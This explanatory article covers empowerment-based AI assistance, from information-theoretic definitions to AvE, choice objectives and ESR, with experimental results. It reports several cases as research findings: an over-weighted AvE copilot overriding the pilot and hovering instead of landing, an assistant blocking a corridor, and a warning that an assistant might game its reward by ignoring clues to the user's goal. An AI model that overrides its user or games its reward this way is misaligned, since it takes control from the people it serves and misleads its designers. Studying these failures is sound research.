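# How Control Is Divided Between Humans and AI, Measured by Empowerment

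## Empowerment and how a human-AI pair is modelled

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can change what happens next. Its mathematics comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s to describe how much a telephone or telegraph line can carry. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in *Empowerment* to treat an agent's surroundings as such a line, with the agent's actions as the input and the changes it can perceive as the output. They were looking for one quantity behind the many things that living creatures seem to strive for, from sugar for a bacterium to money for a person, all of which give their owner more options.

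Researchers at first used empowerment mostly to drive single simulated agents and robots. Some now use it to train AI assistants, which learn to raise the empowerment of the human they work with without guessing what that human wants. When a person and an AI act on the same world, the outcomes depend on both of them, which raises the question of how much control each one has. Measuring this requires a few definitions and a model of the pair.

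### Bits, buttons and channels

Picture a person at a panel with four buttons. Someone in the next room has no idea which button the person will press, so all four are equally likely as far as they can tell. Two yes-or-no questions settle the matter: is the button in the left half, and is it in the top row? The uncertainty is therefore 2 bits. Entropy extends this count to unequal chances. For possibilities x with probabilities p(x), it is

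H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which comes to 2 for four equal chances, 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty.

Now wire the buttons to lamps in the next room. If each button lights a lamp of its own, the observer there can read off exactly which button the person pressed. The uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 0, so the lamps carry 2 bits about the press. If the buttons work in pairs, with the left two lighting a red lamp and the right two a green one, the observer learns left or right and nothing more. One bit of uncertainty remains, and the lamps carry 1 bit. If none of the buttons works, they carry 0. This drop in uncertainty is the mutual information between the action A and the resulting state S. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, write it as

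I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S),

where the last term is the entropy of A that remains once S is known.

Mutual information depends on how often the person presses each button as well as on the wiring. On a panel where three buttons light the red lamp and the fourth lights the green one, someone who presses all four equally often sends 0.81 bits, because red comes up three times in four. Someone who presses the fourth button half the time sends 1 bit, which is the most this panel allows. The maximum mutual information over every way of choosing the input is called the channel capacity, and it depends only on the wiring.

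Mutual information and channel capacity also differ in how they treat causation. Mutual information is symmetrical, so it can be as high for a person who taps along with a blinking lamp as for a person who makes the lamp blink. Channel capacity, as Klyubin and colleagues point out, assumes that the sender can set the input freely, so it measures influence in one direction, from action to effect.

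### The 2005 definition

Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent that is free to perform any sequence of n actions and then takes a reading of its sensors n steps on. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the one to the other. Work on assistance usually puts the state of the world in place of the sensor reading, which gives, for a starting state s,

E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s),

with the maximum running over all probability distributions of action sequences. A value of 0 means that nothing the agent does makes a difference to the outcome. Actions with the same effect count as one, and whether two effects are the same depends on what one chooses to look at. Turning a page with the left hand or the right is a single action if only the visible page matters, and two actions if the agent also feels which hand is moving.

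Without chance, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes within reach. Suppose the four buttons move a cart one square north, south, east or west across an open floor. One press can put the cart on any of four squares, so the one-step empowerment is 2 bits. Two presses allow sixteen sequences, but many end on the same square, so only nine squares are reachable. The two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, rather than the 4 bits that sixteen distinct outcomes would give. In a corner, where walls block two of the four moves, the cart can reach only six squares in two presses, and the value drops to about 2.6 bits. Chance lowers empowerment further, because an outcome that several actions could have produced gives less information about which action was taken.

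Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, treat the distribution that reaches the maximum as a device for scoring a state, separate from the policy by which the human acts. The distribution does not forecast what the agent will do. To send as much information as possible, a person would have to spread their actions over all the distinguishable outcomes, including those that nobody would want. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, illustrate the point with a cliff. An agent at the edge can jump, which an agent further back cannot, and this extra option can raise the score of the spot. The agent still does not jump if it would break at the bottom or face a long climb back, because it calculates the empowerment of each state it could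 enter next and moves to the one with the highest value.

Owning things can be valuable for a similar reason. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, observe that most people would rather have a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle in the house. The corkscrew increases what its owner could do, even if they never use it.

The original definition assumes that the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance, but people adjust to what happens. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) describes Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 version, in which each action may depend on everything observed so far. This brings back the problem of the person tapping along with the lamp, because the world now also influences the actions. Directed information solves this by adding up, step by step, the information that the actions so far provide about the newest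 observation beyond what earlier observations already provided. Abel and colleagues restate a conservation law that the total mutual information between actions and observations equals the directed information from actions to observations plus the directed information from observations to actions. Only the first part counts towards empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this version for the human in their model because it is never smaller than the original and so gives the most generous estimate of the person's influence.

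### Two agents in one world

Most research on empowering assistants uses the same simple model, which *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) adapts from earlier work on assistance. At each moment the world is in some state s, which includes the situation of both the human and the AI. The human takes an action h and the AI takes an action r (the papers tend to call the AI a robot). The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, h, r). The human and the AI each follow a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in every state. π(r | s) denotes the AI's policy.

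The human controls only h. What h brings about depends on what the AI does in the same moment, so the human's channel is an average over the AI's actions:

p(s′ | s, h) = Σ π(r | s) P(s′ | s, h, r),

where the sum runs over r. Human empowerment is the capacity of this channel. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues set it up in just this way, and the important thing about the formula is that the AI's policy sits inside it. For the human, the AI is part of the wiring.

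In the earlier panel, every button lights its own lamp. Now suppose an AI controls a switch. With the switch on, the panel works as before, but with it off, the first lamp lights whichever button the person presses. Only the lamps count as the outcome. The person has 2 bits of empowerment if the AI always leaves the switch on and 0 if it always turns it off, although the person, the buttons and the lamps are the same in both cases. If the AI tosses a coin each time, out of the person's sight, the person's empowerment is about 0.8 bits. This is less than the 1-bit average of the two cases because, when the first lamp lights, there is no telling whether the button or the switch was responsible. An assistant can therefore reduce a person's control just by being hard to predict.

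Salge and Polani found the same dependence in a simulation with the roles reversed. They mapped the empowerment of a robot that shuts down whenever it comes too close to a person, then changed only the assumption about how the person would move. The zone of zero empowerment shifted, and the more accurate prediction of the person's movements sharpened the contrast between good and bad positions for the robot. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the human side of this dependence. A person's different actions lead to different states with one assistant but all lead to the same state with another.

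An AI can also change the state so that the human next acts from a better position. In another of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way. The beam doesn't harm the robot, which can block it with its body. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, and low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in their way. When the robot is far away, its exact position makes no difference. A robot that moves to increase the person's empowerment will therefore block the laser, but only when the person is near enough to walk through the gap. It doesn't need to be told that lasers are dangerous or where the person is heading.

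The model does not specify what to assume about the other agents when measuring one agent's empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the AI's policy. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat the other agents' actions as interference in the channel between an agent's actions and its own future state. They assume that each agent draws its actions from the distribution that maximises its own empowerment. Because each distribution depends on the others, they update them in turn until no agent can gain empowerment by changing its own. As the cliff example shows, these distributions need not resemble how the agents actually behave, so the two conventions could give different values for the same person working with the same AI. A third option is to treat the human and AI as a single agent that chooses both actions, which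 gives their joint empowerment and allows us to describe the human's share of it.

### Control that a person has and control that a person uses

Someone who always presses the same button on the fully working panel has 2 bits of empowerment, but their actions carry no information because the observer in the next room already knows which lamp will light. Effective empowerment is the information that actions carry to later states under the person's actual behaviour, without maximising over possible behaviours. For this person it is 0. If they press their favourite button nine times in ten and divide the remaining presses evenly among the other three, it is about 0.63 bits. Effective empowerment can never exceed the empowerment of the same channel, because that maximum is taken over all possible behaviours, including the person's actual one.

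*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiker to explain the difference between being in control and exerting control. A hiker on a summit from which many trails lead down is in control, and exerts control by walking down one trail or another. The paper calls the 2005 quantity potential empowerment, credits Capdepuy with drawing the distinction earlier, and notes that researchers sometimes conflate the two. The confusion matters in practice because an agent that maximises being in control climbs to the summit and stays there, while one that maximises exerting control learns different ways down.

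Assistance research tends to use effective empowerment because it can be estimated from observed behaviour. Myers and colleagues note that they have samples only of how the human and the AI currently behave, and that computing the maximum would require knowing the effects of behaviour the human may never have shown. They therefore measure the mutual information between the human's current action and a state some random number of steps later, and train the AI to increase the discounted sum of these values over time. Yang and colleagues write effective empowerment as a function of the assistant's policy and hold the people's policies constant, so any change in its value is due to the assistant.

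Effective empowerment is 0 both for a person trapped by an obstacle and for a person who has every option but always makes the same choice. A low value alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a lack of options from a settled habit.

### Why anyone would assist without inferring rewards

Goal inference is the more familiar way to build an assistant. The AI watches what a person does, infers their goal and helps them reach it. The general form of this approach is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI infers a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes that the person appears to be maximising. This requires a set of candidate goals and a model of how people behave when they pursue a goal, and it can fail if either is wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors for a person who wants to go through door C. The robot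 wrongly infers that the goal is door B and opens only that door. A robot that raised the person's empowerment would open both B and C. Opening A or D would not increase it further, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how fragile goal inference is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a very slight error in the model of human behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also constructed small biases that make the error arbitrarily large. But they had to choose those biases adversarially, and under assumptions that they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in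 the model. If those assumptions hold, better models of people would steadily yield better assistants. Even with a good model, an assistant must still judge when to settle on a goal. In the block-building task of *MindZero* (2026), a helper that waits too long is of little use, and one that settles too early may work towards the wrong goal and have to change course.

Raising empowerment avoids these errors because its definition doesn't include a goal. The AI needs to know which actions are the human's and how the world responds to them. In experiments by Du and colleagues, goal inference worked better when there were few possible goals and the true one was among them, and they do not present empowerment as a general replacement for it. Because empowerment ignores goals, influence over things the person cares nothing about can count for as much as influence over things they need, which is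 why some researchers prefer measures of power built on goals.

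## Keeping many outcomes within the human's reach

In 2020, Du and colleagues presented Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), to their knowledge the first method to use the idea of empowerment successfully with real people. Salge and Polani had proposed three years earlier that robots should keep people's empowerment high. Du and colleagues describe a person who has to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could push the objects aside so that the person can walk. Either may be the right kind of help, but a person being carried is no longer the one acting. AvE trains assistants to give the second kind of help, clearing the path.

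### A bonus for the human's options

The AI learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn the most reward. AvE adds a second term to the reward:

R(s) = R_task(s) + c · Ê(s).

R_task is the ordinary task reward, which might include a penalty for collisions. Ê(s) is an estimate of the human's empowerment in the current state, and the nonnegative coefficient c sets how much that estimate counts. The AI maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, so it may accept a worse position for the human now if a better one follows.

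The standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes the channel capacity for a small world with known rules, but it does not scale to large numbers of states and actions or to long horizons. Du and colleagues wanted an assistant that could learn while a person was playing a game with it, so they used two shortcuts.

They used the first on a grid of squares. Starting from the current state, the assistant simulates 1,000 trajectories, counts the distinct states in which they end and takes the logarithm. In a world without chance, a large enough sample should bring this figure close to the true empowerment. But the end states include the positions of some movable blocks as well as the human's position. The human cannot move the blocks, so any variety in their positions comes from the assistant.

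Counting end positions doesn't work when positions are continuous, because nearly every trajectory ends at a slightly different point. Du and colleagues instead simulate just 10 trajectories of random actions and take the variance of the end positions. They tested this measure on a pendulum whose true empowerment they knew. The variance and the true empowerment are both highest when the pendulum balances upright, and fairly low when it has too little energy to swing over the top.

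Variance reflects how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Suppose a person on a line can reach two points, 5 metres to the left and 5 metres to the right. This person has 1 bit of empowerment, and if both points are equally likely, the variance is 25. Someone who can reach four equally likely points at −1, 0, 1 and 2 metres has 2 bits of empowerment, but the variance is only 1.25. An assistant that maximises variance would prefer the first position.

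Chance causes trouble for both shortcuts. The mutual information between actions and outcomes can also be written from the side of the outcomes:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

Empowerment is the variety of outcomes minus the variety that remains once we know the person's actions. The shortcuts measure only the variety of outcomes, without the subtraction. Suppose a faulty circuit in the panel with four buttons and four lamps lights a random lamp whichever button the person presses. All four lamps can still light, so counting them gives 2 bits, although the person's empowerment is 0.

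A NeurIPS reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper asked what this would mean for a wheelchair. A bonus for varied outcomes could favour jaywalking, which can end in many ways, over using a pedestrian crossing, which almost always ends with the person on the other side of the street. The published paper acknowledges that the variance measure assumes noise that is weak and uniform across states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accordingly describe AvE as using a proxy based on the diversity of reachable states instead of channel capacity.

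### Freeing a person from blocks

In the first experiment, a simulated human on a grid heads straight for a goal square but is hemmed in by blocks too heavy for it to move. The AI can move a block to any free neighbouring square. It sees the human and the blocks but not the goal. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals and counted a trial as a failure if the human had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

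The paper compares AvE with an assistant that infers the human's goal. This assistant keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it whenever the human moves. In some trials there were only two candidates, and in others every square on the grid was one. The table also includes an assistant that is given the goal from the start.

| Assistant | Human in the centre, four blocks: success (mean steps) | Human in a corner, two blocks: success (mean steps) |
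|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal among them | 100% (2.57) | 100% (4.35) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% (3.3) | 92% (4.51) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% (2.27) | 90% (4.35) |
| Empowerment, by counting end states | 100% (4.8) | 100% (5.24) |
| Empowerment, by variance | 100% (6.71) | 99% (8.79) |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (1.91) | 100% (4.1) |

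Goal inference fails when the assistant is wrong or unsure about the goal and puts a block on it. The human then stops on the next square and waits. Since the assistant learns about the goal only from the human's moves, it gets no further evidence, and both stay put until time runs out. An assistant that raises empowerment would move the block, because it keeps the human from entering a neighboring square. Du and colleagues therefore see promise in combining the two approaches. A real person might step back or complain, which the simulated human cannot do.

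The human takes longer to reach the goal when the assistant doesn't know what it is. From the centre of the grid, the human needed 4.8 steps on average with the empowerment assistant, almost twice as many as with goal inference and the right pair of candidates. These averages leave out failed trials, which makes methods that fail often look better than they are. When every square is a candidate, the average of 2.27 steps covers only the half of the trials in which the human reached the goal. With the variance shortcut, the human needed more than 4.8 steps on average, and the shortcut's inaccuracy occasionally led the assistant to block the goal too.

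AvE has performed poorly in more complicated worlds. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* repeated the grid test with up to ten blocks. With two blocks, AvE did as well as the paper's newer method, which learns the human's influence from experience, and AvE learned faster. On the harder grids, AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The paper also tested AvE in Overcooked, a cooking game in which the assistant carries ingredients and dishes for a simulated cook. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored about 5 with AvE and 69 with a random assistant, while in a ring-shaped kitchen it scored roughly 6 with either.

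### A copilot for a lunar lander

Du and colleagues used Lunar Lander for their study with real people. In this video game, the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. People find it very hard because the craft moves fast and the controls are crude. The human and the AI each had their own moves on the grid, but here they share one craft. The AI acts as a copilot, passing on the player's input unless it estimates that another action would be better by more than a set margin.

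The copilot has access to the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but it cannot see the flags. Its task reward depends on landing in the right place, so inferring the target from those inputs increases its reward. A reviewer pointed out that the copilot therefore combines goal inference with empowerment. To isolate the effect of empowerment, the study compares two copilots with the same task reward, only one of which also receives the variance bonus.

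The first tests used simulated pilots. The bonus helped most with a pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time, raising the landing rate from 8.5% to 30.7%. It made almost no difference to a pilot that tended to repeat its previous action, whose landing rate was 38.4% without the bonus and 37.3% with it.

Twenty people then played 25 practice games, followed by 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Du and colleagues varied the order of the copilots so that practice wouldn't favor whichever came second. Participants landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that received the bonus, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). Both copilots had already trained on 500 games with a simulated pilot, and one reviewer doubted that they learned much from 50 more with a person. If the reviewer is right, little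 of the improvement came from adapting to the individual player.

A landing rate of 33% leaves plenty of room for better help. In a later experiment with eight people, *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) reported successful landings in 14% of games when people played alone and 68.2% when they had a different kind of copilot. The two studies trained their copilots differently, so their results are only roughly comparable. Participants in the later study also preferred a version that restricted when the copilot could step in, and rated it better for control, autonomy and ease of use.

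Participants in the first study rated their control over the lander's movement, on a scale from 1 to 7, at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it. This difference is not significant after the usual correction for asking several questions (p = 0.175, compared with 0.025 before correction). The correction is needed because the survey had seven such questions, and each additional question makes it more likely that at least one shows a difference by chance. The only significant difference after correction was that people felt the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. On average, they also agreed slightly that this copilot often overrode useful controls (4.5), though they agreed more strongly about the ordinary copilot (5.35).

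Participants' comments suggest that the copilot with the bonus slowed and steadied the craft but left them with less command of the side thrusters. Most could work with this because a slow, stable lander is easier to guide. Even so, the team may have gained control over the landing while the pilot played a smaller part in it.

This effect was much stronger when Du and colleagues made the coefficient c too large. The copilot then tended to override the pilot and just hover. One reason is that the estimate depends only on the state of the craft, so a copilot that ignores the pilot gets the same bonus as one that obeys, as long as the craft passes through the same states. Human empowerment itself would be close to 0 with such a copilot, because the pilot's inputs would no longer change anything.

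The bonus would discourage landing even if the estimate were perfect, because a lander in the air can still come down in many different places and one that has landed can't. One of the conference reviewers made a similar point about the variance measure, arguing that the craft's possible end positions vary less as it nears the flags, so the bonus rewards the copilot for preventing the landing. The task reward has to outweigh this bonus. Du and colleagues tried coefficients between 0.00001 and 10 with simulated pilots and got the best results with 0.001, but an assistant without a well-defined task reward would have nothing to outweigh the bonus.

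### Counting states without looking at actions

AvE requires a simulator to play out its trajectories and knowledge of which actions the human can take. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, proposed a simpler objective that an assistant can in principle learn just by watching. They call the agent being helped the leader, and train the assistant to maximise the leader's choice, which is the variety of states the leader could be in a few steps later.

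Franzmeyer and colleagues measure the leader's choice in three ways. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach in n steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, which also takes into account how likely each state is. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, a quick substitute when looking further ahead would take too much computation. They include only the variety that remains once the assistant's actions are known, so that the assistant's own movements don't count as choice for the leader.

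They tested the first two measures in small mazes where the leader has to reach an apple. In one maze, a door stays open only while the assistant stands on a switch. In another, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a narrow corridor, so the assistant only has to keep out of the way. An assistant that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future held the door open in the first maze and stayed out of the way in the second. With a short look-ahead and the same weight on the future, it stood in the entrance to the corridor and kept the leader away from the apple. The corridor is a dead end with few places to go, so keeping the leader out of it preserved the leader's choices.

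Franzmeyer and colleagues ran AvE in the same mazes with every look-ahead from 1 to 12 steps. AvE opened the door with look-aheads of 2 to 5 steps and left the corridor free with 1 or 2, so only a look-ahead of 2 worked in both mazes. The look-ahead of 10 steps used in the original AvE code worked in neither. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that these failures occur because AvE's count mixes the assistant's options with those of the agent it is helping.

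Immediate choice did well in larger games. In one, two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple at once to collect it. An assistant that maximised the leader's immediate choice helped it collect about as many apples as an assistant that received the leader's own reward. In tag, assistants trained this way protected the leader from its pursuers better than assistants that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because choice gives feedback at every step, while the leader's reward mostly arrives when a pursuer catches the leader. In a third game, the assistant handed out resources to two consumers with different tastes. The consumers failed to get what they wanted about 34% of the time when the assistant did this at random, and about 8% of the time when it maximised choice or knew their tastes. In the apple and tag games, however, the assistant's reward was calculated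 directly from the leader's policy, which nobody could get directly from a real person.

The simpler objective ignores the link between what a person does and what happens to them. Mutual information is H(S) − H(S | A), and entropic choice keeps only H(S). When chance plays no part, H(S | A) is 0 and entropic choice equals effective empowerment. Otherwise, entropic choice can be much higher. A passenger asleep on a bus whose driver picks the route at random could end up in any part of the city, so they have high entropic choice but no influence over where they go. Leaving out the assistant's own actions doesn't help here, because the variety comes from the driver.

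Yang and colleagues make the same criticism of measures based only on which states remain accessible. Other agents or outside forces may keep a state accessible while the person's own actions lose their effect, and the measure would not change. An assistant that maximises it therefore has no reason to prefer that the person, rather than somebody else, brings about the outcomes.

Immediate choice can go wrong even without chance or other people, because it measures only how evenly someone spreads their actions. Suppose all four buttons on the panel are dead, and a person with no preference among them presses each equally often. Their immediate choice is 2 bits, the highest possible value, but their empowerment is 0. The measure assumes that different actions lead to different states, and dead buttons violate that assumption. Franzmeyer and colleagues expected such exceptions to be rare in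 their larger games and found that they did no harm there, but an assistant that takes over a person's decisions can create them.

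## Learning the human's influence from experience

Measures based on variety go wrong because they leave out the link between a person's actions and what follows. Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), which Myers and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, estimates this link from recorded experience. It trains the assistant to maximise effective empowerment, defined as the expected value of

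Σ γᵗ I(hₜ; s⁺ | sₜ),

where the sum runs over all time steps t. Here hₜ is the human's action at time t, and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. To draw the delay, one moves forward a step at a time and stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, the delay averages ten steps. The factor γᵗ gives later moments less weight, but they still count, so the assistant can gain by preparing a better position for the human.

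### Telling real futures from random ones

The human and the assistant first act together while the algorithm records what happens. The algorithm then picks moments from this record and pairs each with a later state from the same episode. A neural network learns to match each moment in a batch with its own later state rather than those of the other moments. With this technique, called contrastive learning, the network doesn't have to predict complete future states, which is hard in a large world.

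The network gives each possible pair a score. After enough training, the score is the logarithm of how much more likely the future is after this moment than in the data as a whole, up to a constant. ESR learns two such scores. The first takes into account the state s, the assistant's action r and the human's action h, while the second leaves out h. Subtracting the second from the first gives

log [P(s⁺ | s, r, h) / P(s⁺ | s, r)],

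plus a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best if all episodes last equally long. The difference is positive when the human's action made this future more likely and negative when it made it less likely. ESR uses it as the assistant's reward. Averaged over many futures, the reward is the mutual information between the human's action and the later state.

Suppose a person at a fork is equally likely to turn left, toward one room, or right, toward another. When the corridors are clear, the person is in the room they turned toward at the later moment 90% of the time and in the other room 10% of the time. The left room makes up 20% of all futures in the data, because the person also spends time elsewhere. After a left turn that ends in the left room, the first score is log₂(0.9/0.2) = 2.17 and the second is log₂(0.5/0.2) = 1.32, so the reward is 0.85 bits. If the left turn ends in the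 right room instead, the reward is log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits. The average reward is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits.

If boxes are added to the corridors, so that the person often has to turn back and reaches the intended room only 60% of the time, the average reward falls to 0.03 bits. If the person faces this choice at every step and γ = 0.9, leaving the boxes in place is worth 0.03 × 10, or 0.3 bits in total. If the assistant can clear the boxes in one step, but blocks the fork completely while doing so, clearing them brings nothing in that step and 0.53 bits in every later one, for a total of about 4.8. A greedy assistant, which considers only the immediate reward, would leave the boxes in place. When Myers and colleagues tested a greedy version of ESR, it did far worse than the standard one.

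They also tried leaving the assistant's own action out of both scores. This made learning considerably slower or less successful, especially in grids with many blocks, probably because the estimates became noisier. But including that action changes what the reward measures. For example, on the panel where an AI tosses a hidden coin to decide whether the buttons work, ESR's reward would be 1 bit, the average of the two cases, although the person has only about 0.8 bits of influence. The reward therefore does not penalize an assistant for the control a person loses because the assistant is unpredictable.

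Training alternates between the two parts of the algorithm. When the assistant changes its behaviour, the human's actions lead to different futures, so the networks must be trained on new experience. The assistant has to gather this experience by trial and error with the person it is supposed to help. It must also see that person's actions, which may be difficult outside a game.

### Spreading the human's futures apart

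If only three later states are possible, every probability distribution over them is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Each of the human's actions gives one such point. When an obstacle makes all the actions end in the same way, the points coincide, and an assistant that moves the obstacle spreads them apart.

Mutual information is the average distance of these points from their centre, with each action weighted by how often the human takes it. The centre is the distribution over futures for someone who doesn't know which action the human took. Distance here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio from the fork example.

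Myers and colleagues equate mutual information with the largest of these distances instead of the average. This is correct only if the human chooses actions with the probabilities that achieve channel capacity. Ji and colleagues, including Myers, later proved that the two are equal in that case.

The distance and the mutual information can differ greatly. Suppose left and right turns at the fork always lead to different rooms. If someone turns left and right equally often, both quantities are 1 bit for either turn. If they turn right only once in a hundred times, the distance for a right turn rises to 6.6 bits, while the mutual information falls to 0.08 bits. ESR maximises the mutual information under the human's actual behaviour, so futures that the human rarely chooses contribute little, even when their distance is large.

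### From influence to reward

Influence helps people only if they can use it to get what they want. Myers and colleagues offer what is, to their knowledge, the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J.

E is effective empowerment, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and e is about 2.718. J is the human's average reward over many possible goals, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem assumes a noisily rational human, who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is the total reward they can expect after that action. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows the human picks the best action more reliably.

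The inequality implies that the human's reward is at least (e/β)√E. If E is 0.04, this minimum is 0.54 for β = 1 but only 0.05 for β = 10. For the same E, the guarantee is therefore weaker when people pursue their goals more reliably.

The theorem also assumes that possible goals are spread evenly over all states. In a kitchen, though, few people care which counter a spare onion is on. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions of goals would generally require a correction in favour of states that people are more likely to want. Making this correction would require a designer to know something about people's goals, but ESR is meant to work without that knowledge.

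Another assumption is that the human can reach every state with some probability. This is too weak if it only means that every state is reachable from the starting state. Suppose the fork ends in two one-way doors, each leading to a room. Both rooms are reachable from the start, but the first step determines which one the person stays in. If the rooms are equally likely to be the goal, that step carries 0.69 nats of information, and the left side of the inequality is at least 0.83. With β = 1, the right side cannot exceed 0.37, because J is at most 1. The inequality fails because a person choosing almost at random can have a lot of influence but gain little from it.

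The proof excludes such cases by treating the far future as independent of any single action, as in a world where people can undo every choice. At a very long horizon, the human's current action then helps predict the future only because it reveals their goal, which determines where they will tend to be. This is correlation without influence, as with the person who taps along with the blinking lamp. A single action also barely changes a reward accumulated over such a long time, so for a fixed β, the human's choices become nearly random and the guaranteed reward shrinks towards 0. The theorem thus offers little assurance about the shorter horizons that matter in practice. For example, Myers and colleagues' standard policy on the grid used a discount factor of 0.9.

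Ji and colleagues have since proved a lower bound on expected reward that doesn't assume a noisily rational human or a very long horizon. They consider an agent that has a set of skills, each a complete way of behaving, and picks the best one after learning the reward. If the reward of each state is drawn independently from the same bell curve around zero, the agent's expected reward is at least about half the mutual information, in nats, between skills and later states. The bound doesn't imply that more information always means more reward. It also requires a finite number of states, and it no longer holds if some states matter much more than others.

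### Tests with simulated people

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR on Du and colleagues' grid, where AvE kept up with it only when there were two blocks. They repeated the training 20 times. With five, seven or ten blocks, ESR earned clearly higher rewards than AvE and two other assistants, one that inferred the human's goal and one that inferred a reward function from behaviour. ESR outperformed the goal-inferring assistant even though that assistant had a model of how the world works and ESR had to learn from experience.

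The second test used Overcooked, with images of the kitchen as input. The simulated cook was a neural network trained by behavioural cloning, which means learning to imitate recorded play. Myers and colleagues report these average scores, with margins of error where available:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 ± 5.4 | 60.3 ± 0.3 | 36.7 ± 1.7 | 59.4 |
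| Coordination Ring | 8.4 ± 0.7 | 6.0 ± 0.2 | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 ± 4.1 | 39.2 ± 0.4 | 5.1 ± 1.3 | 69.3 |

ESR scored highest in all three kitchens. The other two methods never clearly beat the random assistant, so it is the more useful comparison. ESR improved on the random assistant's score by about a fifth in Asymmetric Advantages, a third in Cramped Room, and 40% in Coordination Ring, where that score was very low. The table doesn't include an assistant trained directly on the game's score, so it doesn't show how much of the possible help ESR provided.

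In one Coordination Ring episode, the kitchen had one empty pot and one that was nearly full. The assistant waited until the cook put an onion into the empty pot, then added another to the same pot. Filling the other pot might have produced a soup sooner, but following the cook gave the cook's choice more effect, which is what the reward encourages.

Myers and colleagues tested ESR only with simulated people, so it has not yet been shown to help real ones. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes people playing with earlier Overcooked agents, including some designed with human partners in mind. Even in Cramped Room, the agents could fail to make progress when a person did something slightly unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up the same onion and putting it down again. These agents used other training methods, so ESR might cope better,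 but good scores with a simulated cook are not enough to show that it would.

Later work has also used the objective without ESR's way of estimating it. Yang and colleagues train assistants on 5×5 grids, where simulated users plan a path to a goal that moves each time they reach it. The assistant's reward is the information that a user's next three actions carry about the resulting state. Yang and colleagues estimate it by sampling rollouts, which is feasible because the grid is small and the horizon is short. Their experiments provide evidence about effective empowerment as an objective, but they don't reproduce ESR's results with contrastive learning.

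### A predictable person scores zero

Because mutual information is a drop in uncertainty, it can never exceed the uncertainty about the human's next action:

I(h; s⁺ | s) ≤ H(h | s).

On the fully working panel, this measure gives about 0.10 bits for someone who presses the same button 99 times in 100, and 0 for someone who always presses the same one. In the second case, an assistant could cut the wires to the other three buttons without losing any reward, and it would gain nothing by repairing them. Human empowerment would still distinguish the working panel from the broken one.

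People with a clear aim can be predictable in this way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that if a person's goal and the current situation fully determine each action, the actions carry no information to the outcome once the goal is known. Suppose someone walks straight to one of four doors, depending on where they want to go. The choice carries 2 bits for an observer who considers all four goals equally likely and none for an observer who knows the goal, even though the person walks to the same door with the same effect. A good score therefore depends partly on the assistant not knowing the person's goal. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might exploit the reward, for example by ignoring a clue that reveals the goal.

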